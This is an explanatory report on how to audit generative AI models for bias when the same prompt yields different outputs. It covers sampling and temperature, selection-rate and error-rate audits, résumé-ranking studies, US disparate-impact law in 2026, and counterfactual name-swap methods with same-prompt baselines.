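# Auditing generative AI models for bias when their outputs vary from sample to sample

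## What a bias audit measures when the same prompt gives different outputs

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. Auditors developed the standard methods on classifiers, programs that put each case into one of a few categories, such as "likely to reoffend" or "unlikely to reoffend". *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) cites two well-known failures. Software falsely predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and face recognition failed much more often on dark skin. The evidence in both cases is a count of errors. An audit that compares selection rates or error rates between groups is called an error-rate audit.

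This procedure works poorly for generative models. Much of their output, such as a short story, a holiday plan or a picture of a doctor, contains no decision to mark right or wrong. They also give different outputs to the same request, which complicates an audit even when there is a decision to score.

Bias audits usually concern protected groups, which are the social groups that anti-discrimination law covers. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait. In US federal law, the protected traits include age, color, disability, gender identity, national origin, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation.

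Such a group can suffer two kinds of harm. Allocative harm comes from decisions about who gets something, such as an interview or a loan. Discrimination law developed around such decisions, and Zollo and colleagues note that it still applies directly when a language model screens résumés and picks the candidates to interview. Representational harm comes from the way a system portrays a group or leaves it out, without any decision about an individual. An image generator does this kind of harm when it shows far fewer women than men as doctors and lawyers. The two kinds are not fully separate, since stereotypes can influence later decisions about who gets what.

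### From one answer to a distribution of answers

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so it always returns the same output for the same input. If a loan classifier approves one application and refuses another that differs only in the applicant's sex, those two queries are enough to show that sex made the difference.

Given a prompt x, a generative model draws an output y from a probability distribution, written p(y|x). Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, call this the output distribution. It consists of every output the model could give to the prompt, each with its probability. Differences between outputs to the same prompt under the same settings are sampling variation.

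A language model's output distribution is too large to write down in full. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only 20 tokens. An auditor therefore has to infer the distribution from a small number of samples. Many of those samples will also differ in ways that don't matter. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which have different probabilities but give the same medical advice. Before comparing outputs, an audit needs a scorer, which is a classifier, language model or person that turns each output into a label or a number.

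### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities spread out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case: a customer-service model with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

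At temperature 1, the most likely option, "look up the order", has a probability of 0.637. "Escalate the case" has 0.202, asking the customer for clarification has 0.142, and denying the request has 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to about 0.87 and lowers that of denial to about 0.001. Doubling it to 2 changes them to about 0.45 and 0.08. The options' scores stay the same throughout, and lowering the temperature only concentrates more of the probability on the highest-scoring option.

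The software then picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", and any number from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects "escalate the case". The software adds the chosen token to the prompt, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed, model, prompt, software and hardware produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal add that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only to try to reproduce an answer. Even exact reproduction would not help an auditor much, because repeating one sample gives no information about the other outputs the model could have produced.

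Many image generators instead introduce randomness at the start. A diffusion model, the most familiar design, begins with a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so the prompt "a doctor" can produce a person of a different apparent sex or race each time.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

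In theory, setting the temperature to 0 makes the generative model a fixed function like the classifier. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token at every step.

In practice the outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. The company, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), attributes the variation to changing server load. Servers process prompts together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total, which can be enough to change which of two tokens with almost the same score ranks higher.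 Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, but such software reduces a server's throughput by roughly a third, according to *GYROval*.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects small open models. They ran the same sequences through a model twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at every step. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even rare changes compound over a long answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the solo and batched runs, before the researchers trained the model to separate its leading scores more widely.

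*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, treats temperature 0 as deterministic for reporting purposes, on the grounds that the remaining variation is confined to the few items where two options are nearly tied. That seems right for a test of grammar but less so for a bias audit, because near-ties are also where a small effect of a name could change the answer, and the auditor most wants to read those cases correctly. The numerical noise isn't limited to temperature 0 either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which may affect outputs at higher temperatures too.

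A bigger problem with auditing at temperature 0, which better hardware would not fix, is that it shows only the model's most likely answer and not how likely that answer is. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.51 when the applicant is a man and 0.49 when the applicant is a woman, and otherwise answers "no". At temperature 0 every man gets a yes and every woman a no, so a gap of two percentage points looks like a gap of 100 points. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.6, everyone gets a yes and a 30-point gap disappears. *GYROval* cites a general warning of this kind from the researcher Evan Miller, who showed in a true/false example that moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 shifted the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. If users run the model at its ordinary setting, an audit at temperature 0 does not measure the behavior they encounter.

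Auditors of some recent models have to sample because they cannot choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic returns an error for any request to Claude Opus 5 with a temperature other than the default, and its *Claude Platform release notes* warn that the setting can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

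### Three kinds of variation

Outputs vary with the wording of the task and the particular name or phrase used to represent a group, as well as from sample to sample.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when experimenters repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, about 24% of the outputs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini were distinct. When they altered the prompts slightly, the figure rose to 57%. For the open model llama3.1-8b, the figures were 9% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer, whether or not the prompt was altered. These figures count any change in the text, so they don't directly measure bias, but they show that a reworded prompt is in effect a new prompt with its own output distribution.

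Rewording a prompt can also make an apparent bias appear or disappear. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied how OpenAI's ChatGPT responds to users with different names. One request asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested educational projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix differed between two users' names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix was the same for both names. Whether an audit found a bias on this question would therefore have depended on which wording it tested.

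Variation between cues is easier to overlook. A demographic cue is the part of a prompt that signals a group, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label. Eloundou and colleagues note a limitation of their method: language models pick up gender, race, religion and age from names to varying extents. Mary and Melissa are both usually women's names, but they may suggest women of different ages, and a model could respond differently to each. A result for Mary would then partly reflect that particular name as well as gender.

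Repeating a prompt helps with only one kind of variation, so an auditor needs to know which kind is present. Ten thousand answers to John and ten thousand to Mary would measure the difference on the "5 projects" prompt very precisely, but would show nothing about the "some projects" prompt or about James and Emily. To learn about those, the auditor has to vary the wording and the names.

### John and Mary

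The simplest audit uses one wording and one name per group. If a model asked for career advice recommends engineering in half of its answers to John and half of its answers to Mary, it shows no difference between them on this question.

Suppose a model suggests engineering half the time, whether the user is named John or Mary. If an auditor asks once under each name, there are four possible results, each with probability 1/4: both get engineering, neither does, only John does, or only Mary does. The two answers differ half the time, and in a quarter of all pairs only John gets engineering, which matches a familiar stereotype. Over 1,000 similar questions, the auditor should expect about 250 such pairs, which could look like strong evidence of bias even though the model treats the two names identically.

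In the other 250 mismatched pairs, only Mary hears "engineering", which is a sign that something is wrong with the reading. Eloundou and colleagues include such pairs by measuring harmful stereotypes as the net difference between pairs that fit a stereotype and pairs that reverse it.

If the model recommends engineering to both names with the same probability p, a single pair of answers differs with probability 2p(1−p). That is 50% when p is 0.5 and still 18% when p is 0.9. An auditor who compares only one pair can also miss real bias. If the model recommends engineering to John 70% of the time and to Mary 30% of the time, the two answers will still match in 42% of pairs.

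Eloundou and colleagues caution that nobody can draw conclusions from one or two responses, and they base their claims on many more. They give an example of two responses that seem to show a pattern, both from an early version of GPT-4o mini, before the reinforcement learning stage of its training. Given the bare prompt "What is 44:4", the model mentioned adults and infants to a user named Melissa, and chromosomes and genetic algorithms to a user named Anthony.

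A bias audit aims to measure the difference between two output distributions, p(y|John's prompt) and p(y|Mary's prompt). Any single pair of answers is weak evidence about that difference. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference and on how many wordings and names the audit's conclusion is meant to cover.

Auditors have tried four ways of measuring bias when the same prompt gives different outputs. The first is to keep the error-rate audit by turning each output into a decision or a score and comparing the rates between groups. The second is to use counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the demographic cue, and compare the responses. The third, a distributional approach, is to sample many outputs and either test whether the distribution of text differs between groups or count who appears in a large set of images or stories. The fourth is to audit the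 model in the setting where people use it, with real tasks, long conversations and the decisions that follow from them.

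## The case for comparing decision and error rates between groups

Supporters of error-rate audits focus on the people a decision affects. An applicant who is denied an interview loses the same opportunity whether a recruiter, a scoring formula or a language model made the decision. The model's wording may change from run to run, but if each answer amounts to a yes or a no, an auditor can count the yeses in each group, as with a classifier.

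US law has compared outcomes between groups for decades. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that produces unjustified gaps between groups. Zollo and colleagues explain that an employer can sometimes justify a disparate impact by a business need, but has to stop using the tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. An auditor can look for such a gap using only the decisions and the applicants' groups, without knowing how the model reached its answers.

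Comparing rates between groups helps when nobody knows which details of an application signal the applicant's group. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Recommendation rates differed by race for many of the jobs, even though the games contain no overt demographic information, such as a name, that an auditor could swap to test for bias.

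### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favorable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and recommends 60 from group A and 45 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's impact ratio is 45/60 = 0.75.

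Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so this model fails. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination.

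A low ratio can also be luck, so Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the gap is statistically significant as well. Their test statistic is

z = (s(A) − s(B)) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n(A) + 1/n(B))],

where s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The usual cutoff is 1.96. In the example p is 0.525 and z is 2.12, so the gap passes. With the same selection rates but only 40 applicants in each group, z falls to 1.34, and the auditor could not rule out chance. Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, complain that fairness testing relies largely on fixed thresholds, although a narrow pass or failure in a small sample may mean very little.

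The result also depends on what the auditor treats as one selection process. The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Pooling all the applications gives selection rates of 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similarly favorable result.

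US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on them. That figure fell to 10.6% after a correction for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have advanced at the most favored group's rate. Pooling the jobs hid these disparities because a job that favored a group could cancel out one that disfavored it.

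### Error rates

Selection rates don't depend on whether the decisions were correct. An auditor who knows which applicants were qualified can also compare true and false positive rates between groups. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts. A model satisfies equal opportunity if its true positive rate is the same in every group, and equalized odds if both rates are.

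The 60% and 45% selection rates above can occur with very different error rates. The table shows group A and two possible versions of group B, each with 100 applicants.

| | Qualified | Qualified and accepted | Unqualified and accepted | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| Group B, fewer qualified | 40 | 36 | 9 | 45% | 90% | 15% |
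| Group B, equally qualified | 60 | 39 | 6 | 45% | 65% | 15% |

If only 40 people in group B are qualified, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails the four-fifths rule, and the whole gap comes from the applicant pool. If 60 are qualified, the model rejects 21 qualified people from group B but only 6 from group A, and violates equal opportunity.

Error rates are only as reliable as the label "qualified", even if they look like the better measure here. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that fairness researchers commonly assume the recorded labels reflect past discrimination. If managers undervalued group B's work for years, a model trained and audited on their ratings could satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce their bias.

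Labels are less of a problem in face analysis, which partly explains why *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) became the model for this kind of audit. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified each by gender and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

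The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The highest rate was for IBM's program, which misclassified 12.1% of all the photographs. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden most of the problem, and even reporting separate error rates for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated it.

### New York's audit law and the federal retreat

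New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit, based on selection rates, of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The audit must take place no more than a year before a tool is used. *New York City set to enforce AI law* (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023) reports that the city issued its final rules in April 2023 and planned to enforce them from July 5 of that year.

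For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces a score instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The formulas also use one result per applicant, so an auditor can comply without running any application through the tool twice.

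Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's own agency had found one. The agency has committed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

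The federal government spent 2026 withdrawing its support for disparate-impact rules. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The office concluded that the EEOC's rules, including the Uniform Guidelines, adopt an unconstitutional reading of the statute. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

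The Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule the same month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). On December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The commission also voted 2–1 that day to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) describes those reports as one of the first things investigators checked.

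An employer can still lose a lawsuit over a gap in selection rates, because Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into Title VII and an agency cannot repeal a statute. But the EEOC, the main federal enforcer, no longer supplies a number for when a gap is too large. It said in its notice that this change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. New York's law still requires employers to publish the ratio.

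### When the decision is itself a random draw

Extending the method to a language model takes one change. Let q(i) be the probability that the model accepts applicant i, at the settings the employer really uses. A group's selection rate is then the average of these probabilities over its n members:

S = (1/n) Σ q(i).

The auditor estimates q(i) by submitting the same application many times and taking the share of acceptances. The true positive rate is the average of q(i) over qualified applicants, and the false positive rate is the average over unqualified ones. A trained classifier is the special case in which every q(i) is 0 or 1. Supporters can fairly say that sampling variation requires more queries without changing what the auditor measures.

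However, averaging can hide differences in how consistent a model's decisions are for each group. Suppose a model always accepts the same 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and always rejects the other 40, while everyone in group B has a 0.6 chance of acceptance. Both groups have a selection rate of 60%, so the impact ratio is 1. But two runs always agree about a given member of group A, while they disagree about a given member of group B 48% of the time.

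The randomness in group B's decisions does more than make people anxious. If each group has 100 people, 60 of them qualified, and the model accepts exactly the qualified people in group A but picks 60% of group B at random, the true positive rate is 100% for group A and, on average, 60% for group B. Comparing error rates would reveal this difference, but an audit of selection rates alone, which is all that New York requires, would give the model a perfect score.

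If an auditor tries to remove the noise by running each application several times and recording the majority decision, the results describe a different system from the one being audited. The table shows the effect on the two groups just described.

| Runs per applicant | Group A selection rate | Group B selection rate | Group A's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% (on average) | 1.00 |
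| 5, majority decides | 60% | 68% | 0.88 |
| 101, majority decides | 60% | 98% | 0.61 |

Majority voting pushes each probability above one half toward 1 and each one below toward 0. Here it creates a large gap in favor of group B that no real applicant would experience. In other cases it could erase a real gap, much as temperature 0 does. If the employer also runs each application 101 times and follows the majority, the last row gives the correct audit result. Otherwise the auditor should average the runs and ideally also report how often they disagree within each group.

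### Trained classifiers are also partly arbitrary

Chance affects classifiers as well as generative models. A trained classifier gives the same answer every time, but its training depends partly on chance, so the developer could have ended up with a different classifier. Cooper and colleagues measured this effect by training many classifiers on random resamples of the same data and comparing their predictions for the same person. They trained 100 models on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another.

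Cooper and colleagues call the chance that two such models agree about a person "self-consistency". If B models produce B0 noes and B1 yeses, their estimate is

1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)),

which runs from about 0.5, a coin toss, to 1, full agreement. With 101 models of a more flexible type, about half of the COMPAS test cases scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. For that last quarter, the prediction was essentially arbitrary. The average gaps in error rates between racial groups were still relatively small, so an ordinary audit would have shown no sign of the problem.

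Predictions can also be more arbitrary for one group than for another. On COMPAS, arbitrariness was about the same across racial groups, but on Old Adult, another standard dataset, predictions were less consistent for men than for women. An auditor can apply the same formula to a language model by using repeated runs of one model instead of retrained models.

These experiments also weaken some older evidence from error-rate audits. When Cooper and colleagues accounted for variation between models, results on most of the standard datasets were close to fair before any correction. A gap between groups in a single trained model may partly reflect the particular sample it was trained on.

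Sampled language models and deterministic classifiers therefore differ in degree, though chance affects them at different times. With a classifier, chance plays its part during training, and everyone is then judged by the same trained model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by the others that used the same model. A sampled language model makes a new random draw for each application. It's not obvious which is worse for an applicant, since a shared classifier can lock someone out of several employers at once, while sampling makes each result depend partly on chance.

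### Bloomberg's résumé test

In March 2024, Bloomberg reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published a selection-rate audit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now outdated, but the audit still illustrates the method and its pitfalls. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* quotes the procedure. For each of four real jobs, the reporters prepared eight nearly identical résumés. They gave each résumé a name typical of one of eight groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women), shuffled the order and asked the model to rank them. They did this 1,000 times, according to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). A group's selection rate was the share of rankings in which its résumé came first, so an unbiased model would give each group a rate of 12.5%.

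For the software engineering job, Black women's names came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-placed group's. *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, from the Online Journalism Awards, reports that Asian women's names came first more than twice as often as Black men's for the financial analyst job. The favored groups changed with the job, and women's names did better for a human resources role. Bloomberg concluded that the gaps would fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

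Failing the four-fifths rule is weak evidence of bias in this design, though. When eight groups share 1,000 first places at random, the group with the most typically gets about 141 and the group with the fewest about 109. The ratio is 0.77, so an impartial model would fail more often than not.

Aline Lerner, writing for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, ran the significance tests that Bloomberg had left out. GPT-3.5's rankings differed between groups by far more than chance would explain for the financial analyst and human resources jobs, but the differences were not significant for the software engineer (p = 0.47) or retail manager (p = 0.22) jobs. None of GPT-4's results was significant, although human resources came close (p = 0.06), and Lerner concedes that 10,000 rankings might have revealed a bias that 1,000 could not.

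These results for GPT-3.5 contradict Lerner's statement that the data contain "no evidence of racial bias". The two analyses' figures for software engineering are also hard to reconcile. If 11% is 36% below the best group's rate, that group came first about 17% of the time, and a gap that wide over 1,000 rankings would be significant at the 1% level. The two analyses may have used different counts. The GPT-3.5 results for the other two jobs are the well-supported part of Bloomberg's finding.

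Later experiments also find that names affect these models, but the size and direction of the effect vary. An and colleagues asked five models to evaluate about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favored women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance of selection shifted by only about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Bloomberg's task probably explains part of the difference, because ranking nearly identical résumés can turn a slight preference into a large gap in how often each group ranks first.

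Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a third design, in which three language models measured how closely each résumé matched a job description. Men's and women's names had equal selection rates in only a minority of the 27 tests, and men's names had the higher rate in most of the others. The direction of bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so a selection-rate audit of one hiring tool can't replace an audit of another.

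### No decision, no rate

All of these calculations require a decision, and much generative output doesn't contain one. Even in hiring, a recruiter may ask only for a summary of each résumé and make the choice alone. An auditor can score the summaries for quality and compare each group's average, but Zollo and colleagues found that groups with equal quality scores can still be selected at different rates.

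Calculating an error rate requires a right answer to compare each decision with. Hiring rarely provides one, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Pymetrics used at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role as its examples of success, so it judged applicants by how closely they resembled people already hired. For an open-ended request such as career advice, there may be no defensible standard for a right answer.

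## The case for changing only the demographic detail in a prompt

An auditor can use counterfactual prompts to test for bias even when the outputs contain no decisions to count and there is no right answer to check them against. The auditor writes one request, changes only the demographic cue and compares the outputs. Since nothing else in the prompt differs, only the cue can explain a difference between the two output distributions. This reasoning applies to cover letters and bedtime stories as well as loan decisions.

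Counterfactual prompts also rule out differences in the applicant pool as an explanation for a gap between groups. The groups are equally qualified because they contain the same applicants under different names.

### From job advertisements to prompts

Social scientists developed the design to test employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. One of each pair had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Greg Baker. They assigned the names at random, so across all 4,870 résumés, those with Black names and those with white names listed the same experience and education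 on average.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate more for white names (from 8.5% to 10.8%) than for Black names (from 6.2% to 6.7%).

One employer's response showed very little, since 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks at all. For 111 advertisements, the employer called more white applicants than Black ones, and for 46, the employer called more Black applicants than white ones. If employers had ignored the names, those 157 advertisements should have split roughly in half, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 111 to 46.

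A language model is easier to test than an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the experiment. An auditor can do this with a model thousands of times by starting a new conversation each time.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the underlying idea a formal definition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the person's group, X their other observed details and Ŷ the system's prediction. The system is counterfactually fair if

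P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The arrow means "set the person's group to". The definition compares probabilities, so it already suits a model that samples its answers.

However, calculating what would have happened to a person in another group requires a causal model, not just a changed word. The model is a set of equations for how the group affects everything else about the person. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race without using race in its calculation. This is unfair under the definition because the same person, had they been of another race,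 might have owned a car of a different color and paid less.

An auditor who changed only the word for race in the insurance application, and left the red car in place, would find no difference. Counterfactual prompts test whether a model responds to the cue itself, so they can't show whether it penalizes other details that tend to go with the group. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing a swapped descriptor as a test of the words in the prompt rather than a true causal counterfactual.

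### Why a same-prompt baseline is necessary

For language models, the idea often takes the form of a single inequality. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, defines a model M as satisfying "counterfactual invariance" if

E[v(M(x′), M(x″))] ≤ ε,

where x′ and x″ are counterfactual prompts, v measures how much two outputs differ, E takes the average and ε is the largest average difference the auditor will tolerate. The measure v could be a gap in sentiment. It could also simply be 1 when two answers recommend different careers and 0 when they recommend the same one.

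The criterion works for a model that always gives the same output to the same prompt. With sampled output, it can fail an unbiased model and pass a biased one. Suppose ε is 0.2. An unbiased model that recommends engineering half the time fails because its answers differ in 50% of pairs, as in the earlier example. A biased model recommends engineering to John 95% of the time and to Mary 85% of the time, but it passes because its answers differ in only 18.5% of pairs.

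The missing piece is a same-prompt baseline, which is how often two answers to an unchanged prompt differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who call it the instability floor, worked out exactly how it relates to the effect of the cue. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p under one name and q under the other, then

share of pairs that differ = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term is the average of the two names' baselines, and the second is the square of the name's effect. For the biased model above, the baselines are 9.5% for John and 25.5% for Mary, which average 17.5%. The name's ten-point effect, when squared, adds only one percentage point.

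Squaring makes real effects hard to see in a count of mismatches. The choice of baseline can also mislead. An auditor who measured only Mary's baseline would find that John's and Mary's answers differ less often (18.5%) than two answers to Mary (25.5%), and might conclude that the model is fair. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a mismatch rate no higher than the baseline is not evidence of fairness.

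They also measured how large the baseline can be. They had a model work through 16 invented medical cases in stages, from triage to prescribing, and repeated each case ten times with the same patient description. The model, which the software that ran it listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. In an earlier pilot, a model received the same description of a case with signs of heart damage twice and recommended intensive care only once. If the two prompts had described patients of different races, that disagreement would have looked like discrimination.

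An auditor can't rely on a baseline that someone else measured. The average baseline ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. The baseline also varied widely within a model. For the first model, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from a few borderline cases.

An auditor can avoid the squaring problem by counting how many mismatched pairs favor each group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their 157 advertisements. If the cue has no effect, each mismatched pair is equally likely to favor either group. McNemar's test checks for an imbalance between the two counts, and it needs only one answer per group for each case. It can miss effects that cancel out, such as when a model favors women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, so an auditor should also look at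 each task separately.

### Replaying real chats under other names

OpenAI's study of user names applies this directional counting to open-ended text on a very large scale. Most earlier audits looked at how a model treats people it evaluates, such as job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues studied fairness toward the user, which they call first-person fairness. They argue that people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

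ChatGPT can get a user's name from Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. Because it stores the name separately from the request, the researchers could generate new answers to a real request as if someone with a different name had sent it. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

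A language model sorted about 11.4 million real prompts by purpose. About 30% fit one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, in nine domains from art to travel. The researchers kept at most 20,000 prompts per task, plus a random sample of all chats, for a total of 1.1 million. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. For each prompt, they drew two random names per group, which gave four pairs of answers to compare. They had 30 names for comparing men and women and another 320 for comparisons that also involved race. GPT-4o scored the answers on three measures.

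The simplest measure was the quality of each answer, which GPT-4o rated on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race.

The main measure was the net rate of harmful stereotypes. The scorer saw a request and two answers, without the names. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would stereotypically go to whom. The researchers hid the groups because a scorer that knew them in early trials called nearly every difference harmful. It often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. The scorer also judged each pair in both orders, in case it favored whichever answer came first.

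For a prompt x and groups A and B, the net rate is

h(x, A, B) = h_F(x, A, B) − h_R(x, A, B),

where h_F is the probability that a random pair of answers fits the stereotype and h_R is the probability that it reverses the stereotype. The overall rate H(A, B) is the average of h over all prompts. The probabilities cover the random choice of names and the scorer's inconsistency as well as sampling variation.

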